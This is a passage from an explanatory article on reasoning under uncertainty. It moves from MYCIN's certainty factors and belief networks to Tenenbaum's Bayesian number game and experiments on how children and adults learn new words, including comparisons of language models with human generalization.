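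With three or more competing hypotheses, the independence condition almost always fails. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), give an example with three jars of jelly beans. The first contains a white bean and a black one, the second two white beans, and the third two black ones. Someone receives a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, the probability of the mixed jar stays at one third, so the rule "if black, then the mixed jar" needs a factor of 0. But if a white bean came first, a black one proves that the jar is mixed, and the same rule needs a factor of 1. The draws are independent once the jar is known, but not if all we know is that the jar isn't the mixed one, because the first bean then reveals the color of all the rest. MYCIN had the same problem, since it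 had to choose among many organisms.

### Often good enough

MYCIN nevertheless chose treatments about as well as specialists did. Adams thought it avoided these difficulties because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he doubted that the scheme would do as well in many other fields. Buchanan and Shortliffe largely agreed. MYCIN only had to find a group of the most likely diagnoses, and they would have trusted it less to pick the single best one. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had asked them whether they were modeling how doctors think or how doctors ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could follow.

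In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so a faulty diagnosis could still lead to the right prescription. The result supports using rough numbers in this field, but Clancey and Cooper left the formula unchanged, so they did not test it.

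The choice of method mattered more in Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue samples. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988) tested three methods using one expert's probabilities. A simple form of Bayes' rule, which assumes that findings are independent given the disease, agreed with the best diagnosis in 17 of 24 cases, as did a method close to MYCIN's that multiplied likelihood ratios. A third method, which used exactly x + y − xy, agreed in only 12. Its inputs may partly explain this, because they were the probabilities of each disease given each finding, which already include the prior. The expert who supplied the probabilities also judged which diagnosis was best. Still, by his valuation of the outcomes, using the third method instead of simple Bayes was as bad for a patient as an extra 1-in-100 risk of death.

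People may also find certainty factors harder to use well. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues trained volunteers on a simple invented problem and then had each build an expert system with one of six methods. On some types of problem, the systems that used MYCIN's method were significantly less accurate than most of the others.

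### Belief networks

Belief networks, or Bayesian networks, kept the diagram of linked statements but replaced the certainty factors with probabilities. The idea dates to 1921, and Judea Pearl and others brought it into artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Each node represents an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second may depend on the first. When builders leave out an arrow, they deliberately assume independence instead of inheriting that assumption from a formula.

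Heckerman illustrates the difference with a story about a burglar alarm. Two neighbors telephone Mr. Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing. He then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. With certainty factors, the calls give "burglary" a factor of 0.94. The earthquake is further evidence that the alarm rang, and a ringing alarm is evidence of burglary, so the news raises the factor to 0.99. It should go down, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

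In the belief network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to the two calls, and from the earthquake to the newscast. The builder supplies 12 probabilities, whereas an unrestricted table for six yes-or-no quantities would need 63. Heckerman sets the prior probability of a burglary at 0.01%. With his numbers, the calls raise it to 0.16% and the newscast lowers it to 0.06%. The newscast also raises the probability that the alarm rang from 17% to 73%. Without the calls, the newscast would leave the probability of a burglary unchanged. Reproducing this behavior with rules would require a separate rule for almost every combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz concede that a network needs more probabilities and computation than a simple set of rules, though typically less than those extra rules would need.

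The arrows in a belief network can also run from diseases to symptoms, whereas MYCIN's rules run from findings to diseases. Doctors are usually more comfortable estimating how often a disease produces a symptom, and that figure is more stable because it does not change when the disease becomes more common. Shortliffe himself came to support belief networks, and *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, presents them as a promising way to build practical expert systems.

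The change also made it possible to learn the numbers from cases. Certainty factors had mixed several things together. For example, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because the bacterium is often deadly and resists most common antibiotics, and counting patients could not confirm or correct such a number. A number in a belief network is an ordinary conditional probability, such as the share of streptococcal infections in which the laboratory sees chains. Suppose an expert puts this share at 70% and is about as sure of it as if she had seen ten such infections, seven of them with chains. If the hospital then records forty more, twenty of them with chains, the updated estimate is (7 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 54%. Every further case will move it a little. In the 1990s, Heckerman and others extended this kind of learning to the network's arrows by comparing how probable the recorded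 cases were under different networks.

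## The number game: weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule

The number game uses Bayes' rule to learn a concept itself, whereas a belief network uses it to update the probabilities of diseases its builder has already defined as hospital records come in. Tenenbaum introduced the game in his 1999 thesis at MIT. He admitted that it is artificial, but people know a lot about numbers, and a researcher can write down most of the concepts they are likely to consider.

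### Guessing a concept between 1 and 100

In the number game, a short computer program accepts or rejects each whole number from 1 to 100. It might accept odd numbers, powers of three, numbers below 10 or numbers between 30 and 45. The experimenter picks one or more of the accepted numbers at random and shows them to the player, who judges how likely it is that the program accepts other numbers.

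Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* reports how eight people rated 30 test numbers after seeing each set of examples. The first sets contained a single number. After seeing 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but they rated 8 a little higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 60, they rated 50 higher than 51, and 63 higher than 43. A number could get a higher rating by being close to the example or by sharing an arithmetical property with it.

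People gave much sharper answers after four examples. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with multiples of ten. Other rules also fit the examples, since all eight numbers are even, and 60, 80, 10 and 30 are also multiples of five.

Other sets of four examples fitted no simple rule. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, people accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three numbers below the smallest example or above the largest.

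Many psychologists explained such mixed results with two mental systems, one that applies rules and one that compares new things with remembered examples. Tenenbaum argued that a single calculation could produce both patterns.

### Rules, intervals and a prior

His model has a hypothesis space of 5,083 sets of numbers. Of these, 33 are defined by a rule, such as the odd numbers, even numbers, squares, cubes, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that end in a particular digit. The other 5,050 are all the intervals of consecutive numbers, such as 10 to 20 or 52 to 60, including intervals that contain only one number. Tenenbaum took the two kinds of hypothesis from an analysis of people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. In that analysis, some digits were grouped by a common arithmetical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and others were grouped as neighbors,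 such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

He gave half of the prior probability to the rules and divided it equally among them, so each rule starts at about 1.5%. The other half went to the intervals in proportion to

|h| × e^(−|h| / 10)

where |h| is the size of hypothesis h, meaning how many numbers it contains. This formula favors intervals of about ten numbers over very short or very long ones. But there are so many intervals that even one of ten numbers starts at only about 0.02%. Any given rule therefore has a head start of more than sixty to one over any given interval.

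### The size principle

The likelihood follows from the way the experimenter chooses the examples. If the concept is "even numbers", there are 50 numbers to choose from, and a random draw produces 16 with a probability of 1/50. If the concept is "powers of two", there are only six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and the probability is 1/6. For several independent draws the probabilities multiply, so for n examples

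P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)^n

if h contains all the examples, and 0 if it does not. Researchers call the assumption behind this formula, that the examples come at random from the concept itself, strong sampling.

After 16 alone, the likelihood of "powers of two" is about 8 times (50/6) that of "even numbers". Each further power of two multiplies this ratio by 50/6, so it reaches 69 after two examples, 579 after three and about 4,800 after 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four examples fit "even numbers", but if that were the concept, a number such as 10, 46 or 90 should probably have turned up by now. Murphy describes four powers of two in a row as a suspicious coincidence under "even numbers".

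According to the size principle, when two hypotheses both contain all the examples, each new example multiplies the odds in favor of the smaller one by the ratio of the larger size to the smaller. The smaller hypothesis's advantage therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The principle applies only if the examples come from the concept. Suppose instead that the experimenter picks numbers from the whole range and asks the program about each one. The probability of picking 16 is then 1/100 whatever the concept is, and the program is certain to answer "yes" under either hypothesis. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and their ratio stays at 1 however many such examples there are. This is called weak sampling, and experiments with new words have tested whether people respond to the difference between the two kinds of sampling.

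### From 16 alone to 16, 8, 2 and 64

A version of the model with six hypotheses and equal priors is small enough to calculate by hand. The table shows the posterior of each hypothesis as examples are added.

| Hypothesis | Size | After 16 | After 16 and 8 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 38% | 93% | 99.98% |
| Squares | 10 | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 20 | 10 | 23% | 0 | 0 |
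| Multiples of four | 25 | 9% | 5% | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

The learner then uses hypothesis averaging to predict whether the program accepts a new number y:

P(y is in the concept | examples) = sum of P(h | examples) over every h that contains y

Four of the hypotheses that contain 16 also contain 8, and after the example 16 their posteriors add up to 54%. The number 9 gets 25% because it is a square, while 6 gets 7% because it belongs only to the even numbers and the full range. The number 17, which is close to 16, gets 25%, and the distant 87 gets 2%. Even this small version ranks 8 above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87, as Tenenbaum's eight people did.

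After all four examples, the probability that 32 belongs to the concept has risen from 54% to almost 100%. The probability for 17 has dropped from 25% to about 0.001%, and for 88 from 16% to 0.02%. The learner has used the same formula throughout. Its first answers were graded because the probability was spread over several hypotheses that disagreed about most numbers. The answers became all-or-none when nearly all the probability was on one hypothesis.

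More examples do not always lead to a rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, none of the 33 rules in the full model fits, but 1,248 intervals do. The smallest, 16 to 23, contains eight numbers, and 15 to 24 contains ten. With four examples, the likelihood of the first is only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4, times that of the second. Many overlapping intervals therefore keep some of the probability, and the farther a number is from the examples, the fewer of these intervals contain it. If the examples are more widely spaced, the fitting intervals are longer and a few extra numbers change the likelihood less, so the predictions fall off more slowly with distance.

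The model gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples, although later experiments found that order can affect people's number concepts.

### What the prior contributes

The size principle on its own would favor some odd concepts. "Powers of two except 32" contains five numbers and fits 16, 8, 2 and 64, so it is (6/5)^4, or about two, times as likely to produce these examples as "powers of two". The set of just the four examples is about five times as likely to produce them as "powers of two". A learner that simply maximized the likelihood over all possible sets would always choose the set of examples it had already seen. Murphy argues that such concepts are unnatural and should have a low prior. Tenenbaum's model leaves both of them out of the hypothesis space.

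If the prior gave every possible set the same probability, the learner could not generalize. Under weak sampling, such a prior produces the tie that Mitchell found for a version space containing every subset. An online programming tutorial, *No Free Lunch & Summary*, confirms this for the numbers 1 to 6, where each unseen number gets a probability of exactly 0.5.

Strong sampling does not explain the preference for 32 over 87, which has to come from the prior. Suppose every subset of the numbers from 1 to 100 has the same prior, and the examples are again 16, 8, 2 and 64. For each subset that fits the examples and contains 32 but not 87, there is another that contains 87 in place of 32 and is otherwise identical. The two are the same size, so they have the same likelihood and the same posterior. This makes 32 and 87 equally probable, along with every other number the learner has not seen,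 at about 48% each. If the same four examples kept coming up, this probability would fall toward zero, but it would fall equally for all the unseen numbers.

The right prior depends on what the numbers describe. Murphy gives the examples 1,200, 1,500, 900 and 1,400. If the reader is told that they come from an arithmetical rule, 400 seems likely to belong with them and 1,183 does not. If the reader is told that they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1,183 seems likely and 400 does not. The reader brings different hypotheses to the same examples.

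### Tenenbaum's test of the model

Tenenbaum tested whether the model needed both the size principle and hypothesis averaging by removing each in turn. He measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the predictions explain. The full model's R² was 0.91.

Without the size principle, R² was 0.74. This version did well after one example, but its predictions did not sharpen after four. In Murphy's illustration, three hypotheses fit 16, 8, 2 and 64: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers under 100. If they have equal weight, 88 gets a probability of 2/3, and 87, an odd number, still gets 1/3.

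The version without averaging used only the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples and ignored the prior. It did well when the examples were powers of two or multiples of ten but was too cautious elsewhere, and its R² was only 0.47. In Murphy's simplified 30-hypothesis model, a learner of this kind chooses "powers of four" after seeing 16. It accepts only 4, 16 and 64, and then has to widen its concept when it sees 8. The full model starts broad and narrows with more examples, which Murphy finds more natural because more data should reduce uncertainty.

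These results come from eight people, and Tenenbaum could adjust two numbers to fit their answers: the share of the prior given to rules and the preferred interval length. He also took his hypotheses from people's judgments of similarity. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people combine prior knowledge with examples than about where that knowledge comes from.

Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models*, later used a much larger dataset of about 250,000 ratings to infer people's priors from their judgments. They built hypotheses from operations such as addition and multiplication, and estimated how readily people use each operation. Their models' average predictions correlated highly with people's answers, but a prior that relied strongly on combining operations failed to match some patterns in those answers.

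### People and language models on 255 sets

Bigelow and Piantadosi also published human answers to 255 sets of one to four examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They asked it for a yes or no on every number from 1 to 100 and repeated this ten times. They compared people and o1-mini with a baseline version of Tenenbaum's model that gave rules and intervals equal shares of the prior. Their measure of divergence runs from 0, for identical patterns of answers, to 1.

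People's average divergence from the baseline was 0.36, and o1-mini's was 0.56. The difference was most obvious after a single example. Given only the number 15, 10 or 43, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule such as "multiples of five", but o1-mini accepted little besides the example itself. It moved closer to the baseline with more examples, and with four it was about as close as people were.

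Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini relies on the single hypothesis with the highest likelihood. A variant of the model that uses only that hypothesis, without a prior or averaging, was the closest to o1-mini (0.42) and the furthest from people (0.66). It suits o1-mini because the intervals include those with only one number, so after the example 16 the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is always "16 and nothing else".

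The yes-or-no format may explain part of the result. In the miniature model above, 17 had a probability of 25% after 16. A program with that estimate that always gave the more probable answer would reply "no" ten times out of ten. Ten people with slightly different priors might produce two or three yeses, and their average would look graded. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments and found that repeated runs of one model vary less than people do. Claude Opus's answers had about 10% of the human variability, and GPT-5.2's had 72%.

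The models that Bazigaran and Sohn tested all date from 2024. Besides o1-mini, they included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, which generalized less systematically, and Bazigaran and Sohn called for tests of newer models. Wu and colleagues report one number-game result for three newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of eleven people thought 41 was likely to belong, but all three models accepted it in all ten runs because every example was odd. People seem to have hedged between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties". Wu and colleagues picked this case because the gap between people and models was so large, so it is not typical. It resembles an earlier finding about o1-mini, though. When Bazigaran and Sohn adjusted the prior to fit the answers, the best-fitting prior gave rules a 90% share for people and a 100% share for o1-mini.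 Because Wu and colleagues' case involves three examples, it doesn't show whether newer models generalize from one.

### Do people follow the size principle?

One of Bazigaran and Sohn's results is awkward for the size principle. A variant of their model that replaced (1/|h|)^n with 1 for any hypothesis that fits the examples matched people slightly better than the baseline did, with a divergence of 0.33 instead of 0.36. In Tenenbaum's data, the same change had made the fit clearly worse.

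Part of the explanation may be that the baseline's settings did not suit these participants. Bazigaran and Sohn also fitted the full model, including the size principle, by adjusting the share of the prior that went to rules and the chance that an example is a random number from 1 to 100. The fitted value for that chance was 15% for people. The divergence then fell to 0.30, better than the variant without the size principle, but they kept the variant's settings fixed, and fitting them might have improved it too. Many of the 255 sets also contain fewer than four examples, so the size principle has less effect on them.

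Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, examined where Tenenbaum's model fails to match the same human answers. One case is the pair 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of six up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so two examples favor "multiples of six" by (50/16)^2, or about 10 to 1. The model therefore gives "multiples of six" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" 5%, but people's answers fit "even numbers" much better. People may be applying the size principle only weakly, or "multiples of six" may not occur to them when they see 66 and 78, in which case the model's prior is wrong.

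Lake and colleagues tried to correct the prior by fitting a separate value for each of more than 5,000 hypotheses. On sets kept aside for testing, this raised the correlation with people's answers only from 0.66 to 0.67. When they also let the likelihoods vary freely, it rose to 0.78, so the prior alone does not seem to be the main problem. But the freer model had more than half a million adjustable parameters, and it could change which numbers a hypothesis was likely to produce as well as how much its size mattered, so its better fit doesn't show that people ignore size.

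Their own method combined Tenenbaum's model with a neural network. They first trained the network on 100,000 artificial games generated by the Bayesian model, until its predictions almost matched the model's. They then trained it further on people's answers to 178 of the sets. On the sets kept for testing, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers. A network that skipped the first stage and learned only from people's answers reached 0.54, worse than the original Bayesian model. The human data were too limited to train a network from scratch, but enough to correct one that already had a suitable bias.

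Some of the corrections concern exceptions. After 8, 80 and 48, Tenenbaum's model gives "multiples of eight" a probability of 89%. People also accepted numbers that end in 8, although 80 does not, and numbers in the eighties, although 8 and 48 are not among them. The strict likelihood rules out any hypothesis that excludes an example, so it rules out both of these. Bazigaran and Sohn's 15% allowance for random numbers would make both possible. With that allowance, the three examples are about 34 times as likely under "multiples of eight" as under "numbers ending in 8". They are also more likely under "numbers ending in 8" than under "even numbers", even though all three are even. The hybrid network learned to accept numbers ending in 8 as people did, but failed to predict that people would accept the eighties.

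## Learning what "fep" means: the approaches tested on children and adults

The number game is artificial, and its players are adults. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied Tenenbaum's model to learning a new word, the problem faced by the child in the park. They taught adults and young children invented words such as "fep" and "blick" from one or three examples, and recorded which other objects the participants gave the same name. They used the results to compare hypothesis elimination, Bayesian inference and associative learning, a simple kind of statistical learning in which a word becomes linked to whatever features are present when the learner hears it.

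A child can learn a word from one example if it comes with a contrast. In 1978 Carey and Bartlett had an adult ask children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one" when the other tray was olive green. Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half remembered the word some five weeks later. A child who hears "fep" as a Dalmatian runs past has no such contrast to show whether the word means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category because it is the name people ordinarily use. "Dalmatian" is a subordinate category and "animal" a superordinate one.

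### Why extra Dalmatians should make no difference

Xu and Tenenbaum's argument runs as follows.

1. After hearing one Dalmatian called a fep, people tend to apply the word to other dogs too.
2. After hearing several Dalmatians called feps, they tend to apply it only to Dalmatians.
3. "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all cover the extra Dalmatians, so the extra examples rule out nothing that the first did not. A learner that only eliminates has no reason to change its answer.
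4. Every fep so far has had the features of a Dalmatian and also the features of a dog. Both sets of features go with the word 100% of the time, after one example or after four. A learner that only tracks correlations has no reason to change its answer either.
5. People must therefore be using something else. Xu and Tenenbaum propose that they notice how surprising the examples would be under each meaning. Four Dalmatians in a row would be a strange run if "fep" meant any dog, but not if it meant "Dalmatian".

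The narrowing in step 2 is now known as the suspicious-coincidence effect.

Giving the learner a fixed preference among the meanings that survive elimination would not make it match people, who move from "dog" after one Dalmatian to "Dalmatian" after four. A learner that prefers the basic level will answer "dog" in both cases, and one that prefers the smallest meaning, a policy known as the subset principle, will answer "Dalmatian" in both. The learner would have to switch preferences as the examples arrive, and nothing in elimination would make it switch. A second Dalmatian could rule out the idea that "fep" is the first dog's name, but that would broaden the meaning rather than narrow it.

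Associative models have a further problem with words that overlap. Many of them treat an example of one word as a counterexample to every other word, so each time the child hears a Dalmatian called a dog, the link between that animal and the word "animal" gets weaker. Xu and Tenenbaum accept that a modeler could build something like the size principle into an associative network, for instance by making it learn faster about specific features than about general ones. They claim only that correlation is not enough by itself.

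### Nine animals

Suppose the child's world contains nine animals. Six of them are dogs, and three of the dogs are Dalmatians. The child considers three meanings and begins by favoring the basic level, with priors of 20% for "Dalmatians", 60% for "dogs" and 20% for "animals". The speaker picks each example at random from the feps and may pick the same one twice. The likelihood of n examples that fit is then (1/3)^n for "Dalmatians", (1/6)^n for "dogs" and (1/9)^n for "animals". Bayes' rule gives these posteriors, rounded to the nearest percent:

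| Meaning | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After a Dalmatian and two other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 3 | 20% | 35% | 71% | 0 |
| Dogs | 6 | 60% | 53% | 27% | 91% |
| Animals | 9 | 20% | 12% | 3% | 9% |

"Dogs" is still the most probable meaning after one Dalmatian, but "Dalmatians" is well ahead after three. The probability that a poodle is a fep is the sum of the probabilities of "dogs" and "animals", and it falls from 65% after one example to 29% after three. An eliminating learner with the same priors would put it at 80% both times, since all three meanings fit the examples.

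In the last column, a second breed rules out "Dalmatians". The odds of "dogs" against "animals" also rise, from 4.5 to 1 after one Dalmatian to about 10 to 1. The examples fit both meanings, but three dogs in a row would be a little surprising if any animal could be a fep.

A single example that conflicts with a meaning rules it out. If the speaker calls three Dalmatians and then a poodle "feps", the probability of "Dalmatians" drops to zero and that of "dogs" rises to 94%. If the speaker calls one Dalmatian a fep and then says that a Labrador is not one, "Dalmatians" is the only meaning left.

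### Helping Mr. Frog find his toys

Xu and Tenenbaum asked people to help a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language, pick out objects. In the first experiment, 22 students at MIT and Stanford saw photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. On each of the first three trials, they saw one example of a new word: a Dalmatian, a green pepper or a yellow truck. On each of the next nine, they saw three examples, such as three Dalmatians, a Dalmatian with a terrier and a mutt, or a Dalmatian with a toucan and a pig. Each time, they picked out all the other feps from 24 photographs, which included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals, along with similar sets of vegetables and vehicles.

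Two groups of 36 children, aged three and a half to five, then played the game with real toys. Half of each group saw one example of each word and the other half saw three. The first group chose freely from all 24 toys, and the results were noisy. Children who saw one example picked 31% of the basic-level matches, such as other dogs, while those who saw three examples from the same subordinate category picked 13%. Many chose only a few toys. Some seemed especially interested in the Dalmatians, which came from a line of toys based on a popular film.

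The experimenter asked the second group about ten toys one at a time ("Is this a fep?"), and replaced the Dalmatians with terriers and the green peppers with chili peppers. The table gives the percentage of basic-level and superordinate matches that people accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
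|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of the same breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both adults and children accepted about 95% of the closest matches, such as another dog of the same breed, whether they had seen one example or three of that breed. Compared with after one example, they accepted dogs of other breeds less often when all three examples were of one breed and more often when the breeds differed. Neither change would occur if people had settled on "dog" after the first example by ruling out every other meaning.

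The second group of children also provided a more direct test of correlation. The experimenter named a single example three times, putting it down and picking it up again in between, but named each of three examples only once. All the children therefore heard the word three times with almost the same features in view, but only those who saw three separate toys narrowed the meaning. They seem to have counted objects rather than pairings of a word with features, which are what an associative model would count.

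Children were much less willing than adults to extend a word from one dog to other dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults' strong preference for the basic level may be a convention learned from long experience of how people use names.

### The model's fit

To build the model's hypothesis space, Xu and Tenenbaum asked the adults to rate how similar the objects were, then used a clustering program to arrange the objects in a tree. Each cluster, with two exceptions, became a hypothesis. Its size was the average dissimilarity of its members, plus a small constant. Its prior was higher if it stood apart more clearly from the next larger cluster, so "all dogs" had a much higher prior than "dogs with large white patches". In *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) point out that the model considers only 12 of the more than 30,000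 sets that fifteen toys can form. They also work through a case in which the model's probability that a terrier is a fep falls from 71% after one Labrador example to 12% after three.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices. This rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior of the basic-level categories by ten, which they chose to fit the data. The model fitted the children's choices slightly better without the multiplier (0.91) than with it (0.89). These figures are less impressive than they look because each correlation covers only twelve averages, from four kinds of example set and three levels of match. The model's hypotheses also came from the same adults' ratings of the objects, which the experimenters had told them to base on whatever had mattered to them in the word task.

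The comparison with other models is better evidence, because several of them used the same categories. As in the number game, the Bayesian model needed both the size principle and hypothesis averaging. Without averaging, its predictions were all-or-none even after one example. Xu and Tenenbaum also tested a small associative network whose input features corresponded to the same clusters. It strengthened a connection whenever a feature and the word occurred together. This network and two models that judged each new object by its similarity to the examples all failed to narrow the word's meaning after three Dalmatians. The subset principle did well after three examples but generalized far too narrowly after one. Xu and Tenenbaum built these models as generic versions of each approach, so the comparison does not rule out more elaborate associative models.

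The same reasoning applies to meanings that overlap without one containing the other. In a 2002 study by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell, people saw an irregular lump of an unfamiliar material and had to choose between "a blicket", which would name a kind of object, and "some blicket", which would name the material. They tended to choose the material. When they saw several lumps with the same irregular shape, they switched to the object, although both readings fit every lump. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the switch by assuming that people can tell apart more kinds of shape than kinds of material. If so, the lumps would be less likely to share a shape by chance than to share a material by chance.

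### When the learner picks the examples

The size principle depends on strong sampling, so it should not apply when the examples are chosen another way. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a second study, also published in 2007, using simple computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she called one object a fep and asked the child to find two more, promising a sticker for getting both right. The children wanted the sticker, so they chose objects that looked like the first, and she told them they were correct.

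Both groups ended up with three similar objects called feps. But a child who does not yet know what a fep is cannot pick at random from the feps, so the child's choices are weak sampling. In the world of nine animals, if the speaker names one Dalmatian and the child then picks the other two, the chance that a poodle is a fep stays at 65% instead of falling to 29%. Consistent with this, the adults and preschoolers in the study kept the word narrow when the teacher had chosen the examples, and extended it to the basic level when they had chosen the examples themselves.

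The rival accounts have more trouble explaining this result than the original narrowing. The labeled objects are essentially the same in both conditions, so a learner that tracks only which meanings still fit the examples, or only which features go with the word, should treat the two conditions alike.

However, the study was small, with 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times, four of them online. The original difference between the two conditions was about 1.5 standard deviations for adults. In the first replication, with 195 adults, it was 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. That replication had no teacher in the room, only written instructions such as "I will circle three of them for you". Lewis and Frank also excluded 99 of the 294 people they recruited, mostly because their answers fitted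 neither a narrow nor a broad meaning. Across the five replications, people did generalize more narrowly from a teacher's examples, but the effect was much smaller than Xu and Tenenbaum had reported. This suggests that many people distinguish only weakly between the two kinds of sampling, at least on a screen.

### Together or one at a time

A different explanation of the narrowing is that people compare the examples in front of them. Xu and Tenenbaum showed all three Dalmatians at the same time. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, argued that seeing similar things side by side draws attention to the details they share, such as the spots, and helps people remember those details. If so, the narrowing should disappear when the examples come one at a time, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

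Spencer and colleagues tested 58 adults in three experiments. When the three examples appeared together, people accepted 11% of the basic-level matches, compared with 48% after a single example. When the three examples appeared one at a time, for one second each, the result reversed, and people accepted 53% after three examples and 31% after one. In the last experiment, people saw six examples one at a time. By the size principle, six Dalmatians should narrow the meaning far more than three, but people accepted 52% of the basic-level matches, not significantly different from the 40% they accepted after one example.

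Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, including trial order. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults had always seen the single examples first, while Spencer and colleagues had put the three-example trials first in the experiments that showed examples in turn. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults in each, varying the timing, the trial order, whether the trials came in blocks, and whether the same word named the single example and the group of three.

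Lewis and Frank reproduced both earlier results, and the order of the trials accounted for most of the difference. In all six experiments that began with single examples, people narrowed the word's meaning after three examples, by between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations. Three of those experiments showed the examples one at a time. In the six that began with three examples, the narrowing vanished if the examples appeared together and tended to reverse if they appeared one at a time. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three chili peppers treat a later single chili pepper as a fourth example, so they generalize narrowly from it too. If so, giving the later pepper a different name should have stopped people from treating it as a fourth example, but it made no difference to the results.

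Spencer and colleagues had tested the order of the trials in two supplementary experiments. Their figures suggest that it mattered, although they concluded that it did not. With the examples shown together and the three-example trials first, the gap between one example and three was only 8 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in the other, compared with 37 or 38 points in their main replication.

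Testing different people with one example and with three avoids the problem, as Xu and Tenenbaum did with children. The unpublished report *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015) used this design with 511 adults online. The narrowing appeared whether the examples were shown together or one at a time, and even when the three examples were identical.

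Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data and reached a similar result. He used only the first block of trials each person saw, so that earlier blocks could not influence the answers. People gave the word a much narrower meaning after three examples than after one. They also generalized somewhat more broadly when the examples appeared one after another, an effect Lewis and Frank had not tested for separately in this way. But he found no sign that timing changed how much the three examples narrowed the meaning.

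The suspicious-coincidence effect therefore holds up, and it does not depend on seeing the examples side by side. But Xu and Tenenbaum's formula has no term for timing, so it gives the same answer whether three Dalmatians appear together or a second apart, even though people respond differently in the two cases. These experiments also give little direct support to the prediction that narrowing should grow exponentially with the number of examples, because most of them compared only one example with three.

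### Explanations without a list of meanings

In Caplan's proposed model, a learner who sees a labeled object stores its features with different strengths, without comparing a set of ready-made hypotheses. Features that mark the basic level tend to be stronger. Suppose that after the learner sees one Dalmatian, the features of dogs have a strength of 0.8 and those found only in Dalmatians have a strength of 0.3. A poodle lacks only the second set, so its distance from the stored meaning is 0.3. If three Dalmatians appear together, the strengths of their features add up, to a maximum of 1. The Dalmatian features could then reach 0.9, and the poodle would be three times as far away. With a cutoff of 0.5, the learner would call the poodle a fep after one Dalmatian but not after three.

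If the Dalmatians appear one at a time, the learner settles on a meaning after the first. The later ones fit that meaning, so they make the learner more confident in it without changing it. Caplan tuned the model on three of the seven conditions he took from Spencer and colleagues. Across all seven, its predictions differed from people's choices by about 5 percentage points on average.

Caplan's own reanalysis is hard to reconcile with the model, though. If later examples don't change the meaning, people who see three Dalmatians in turn should generalize about as they would from one. Spencer and colleagues found roughly this, but in Lewis and Frank's much larger dataset people narrowed the meaning in both conditions. *Learning words in space and time* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2021) offers another formal model, based on memory and attention, and also starts from the finding that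 showing examples in turn removes or reverses the effect.

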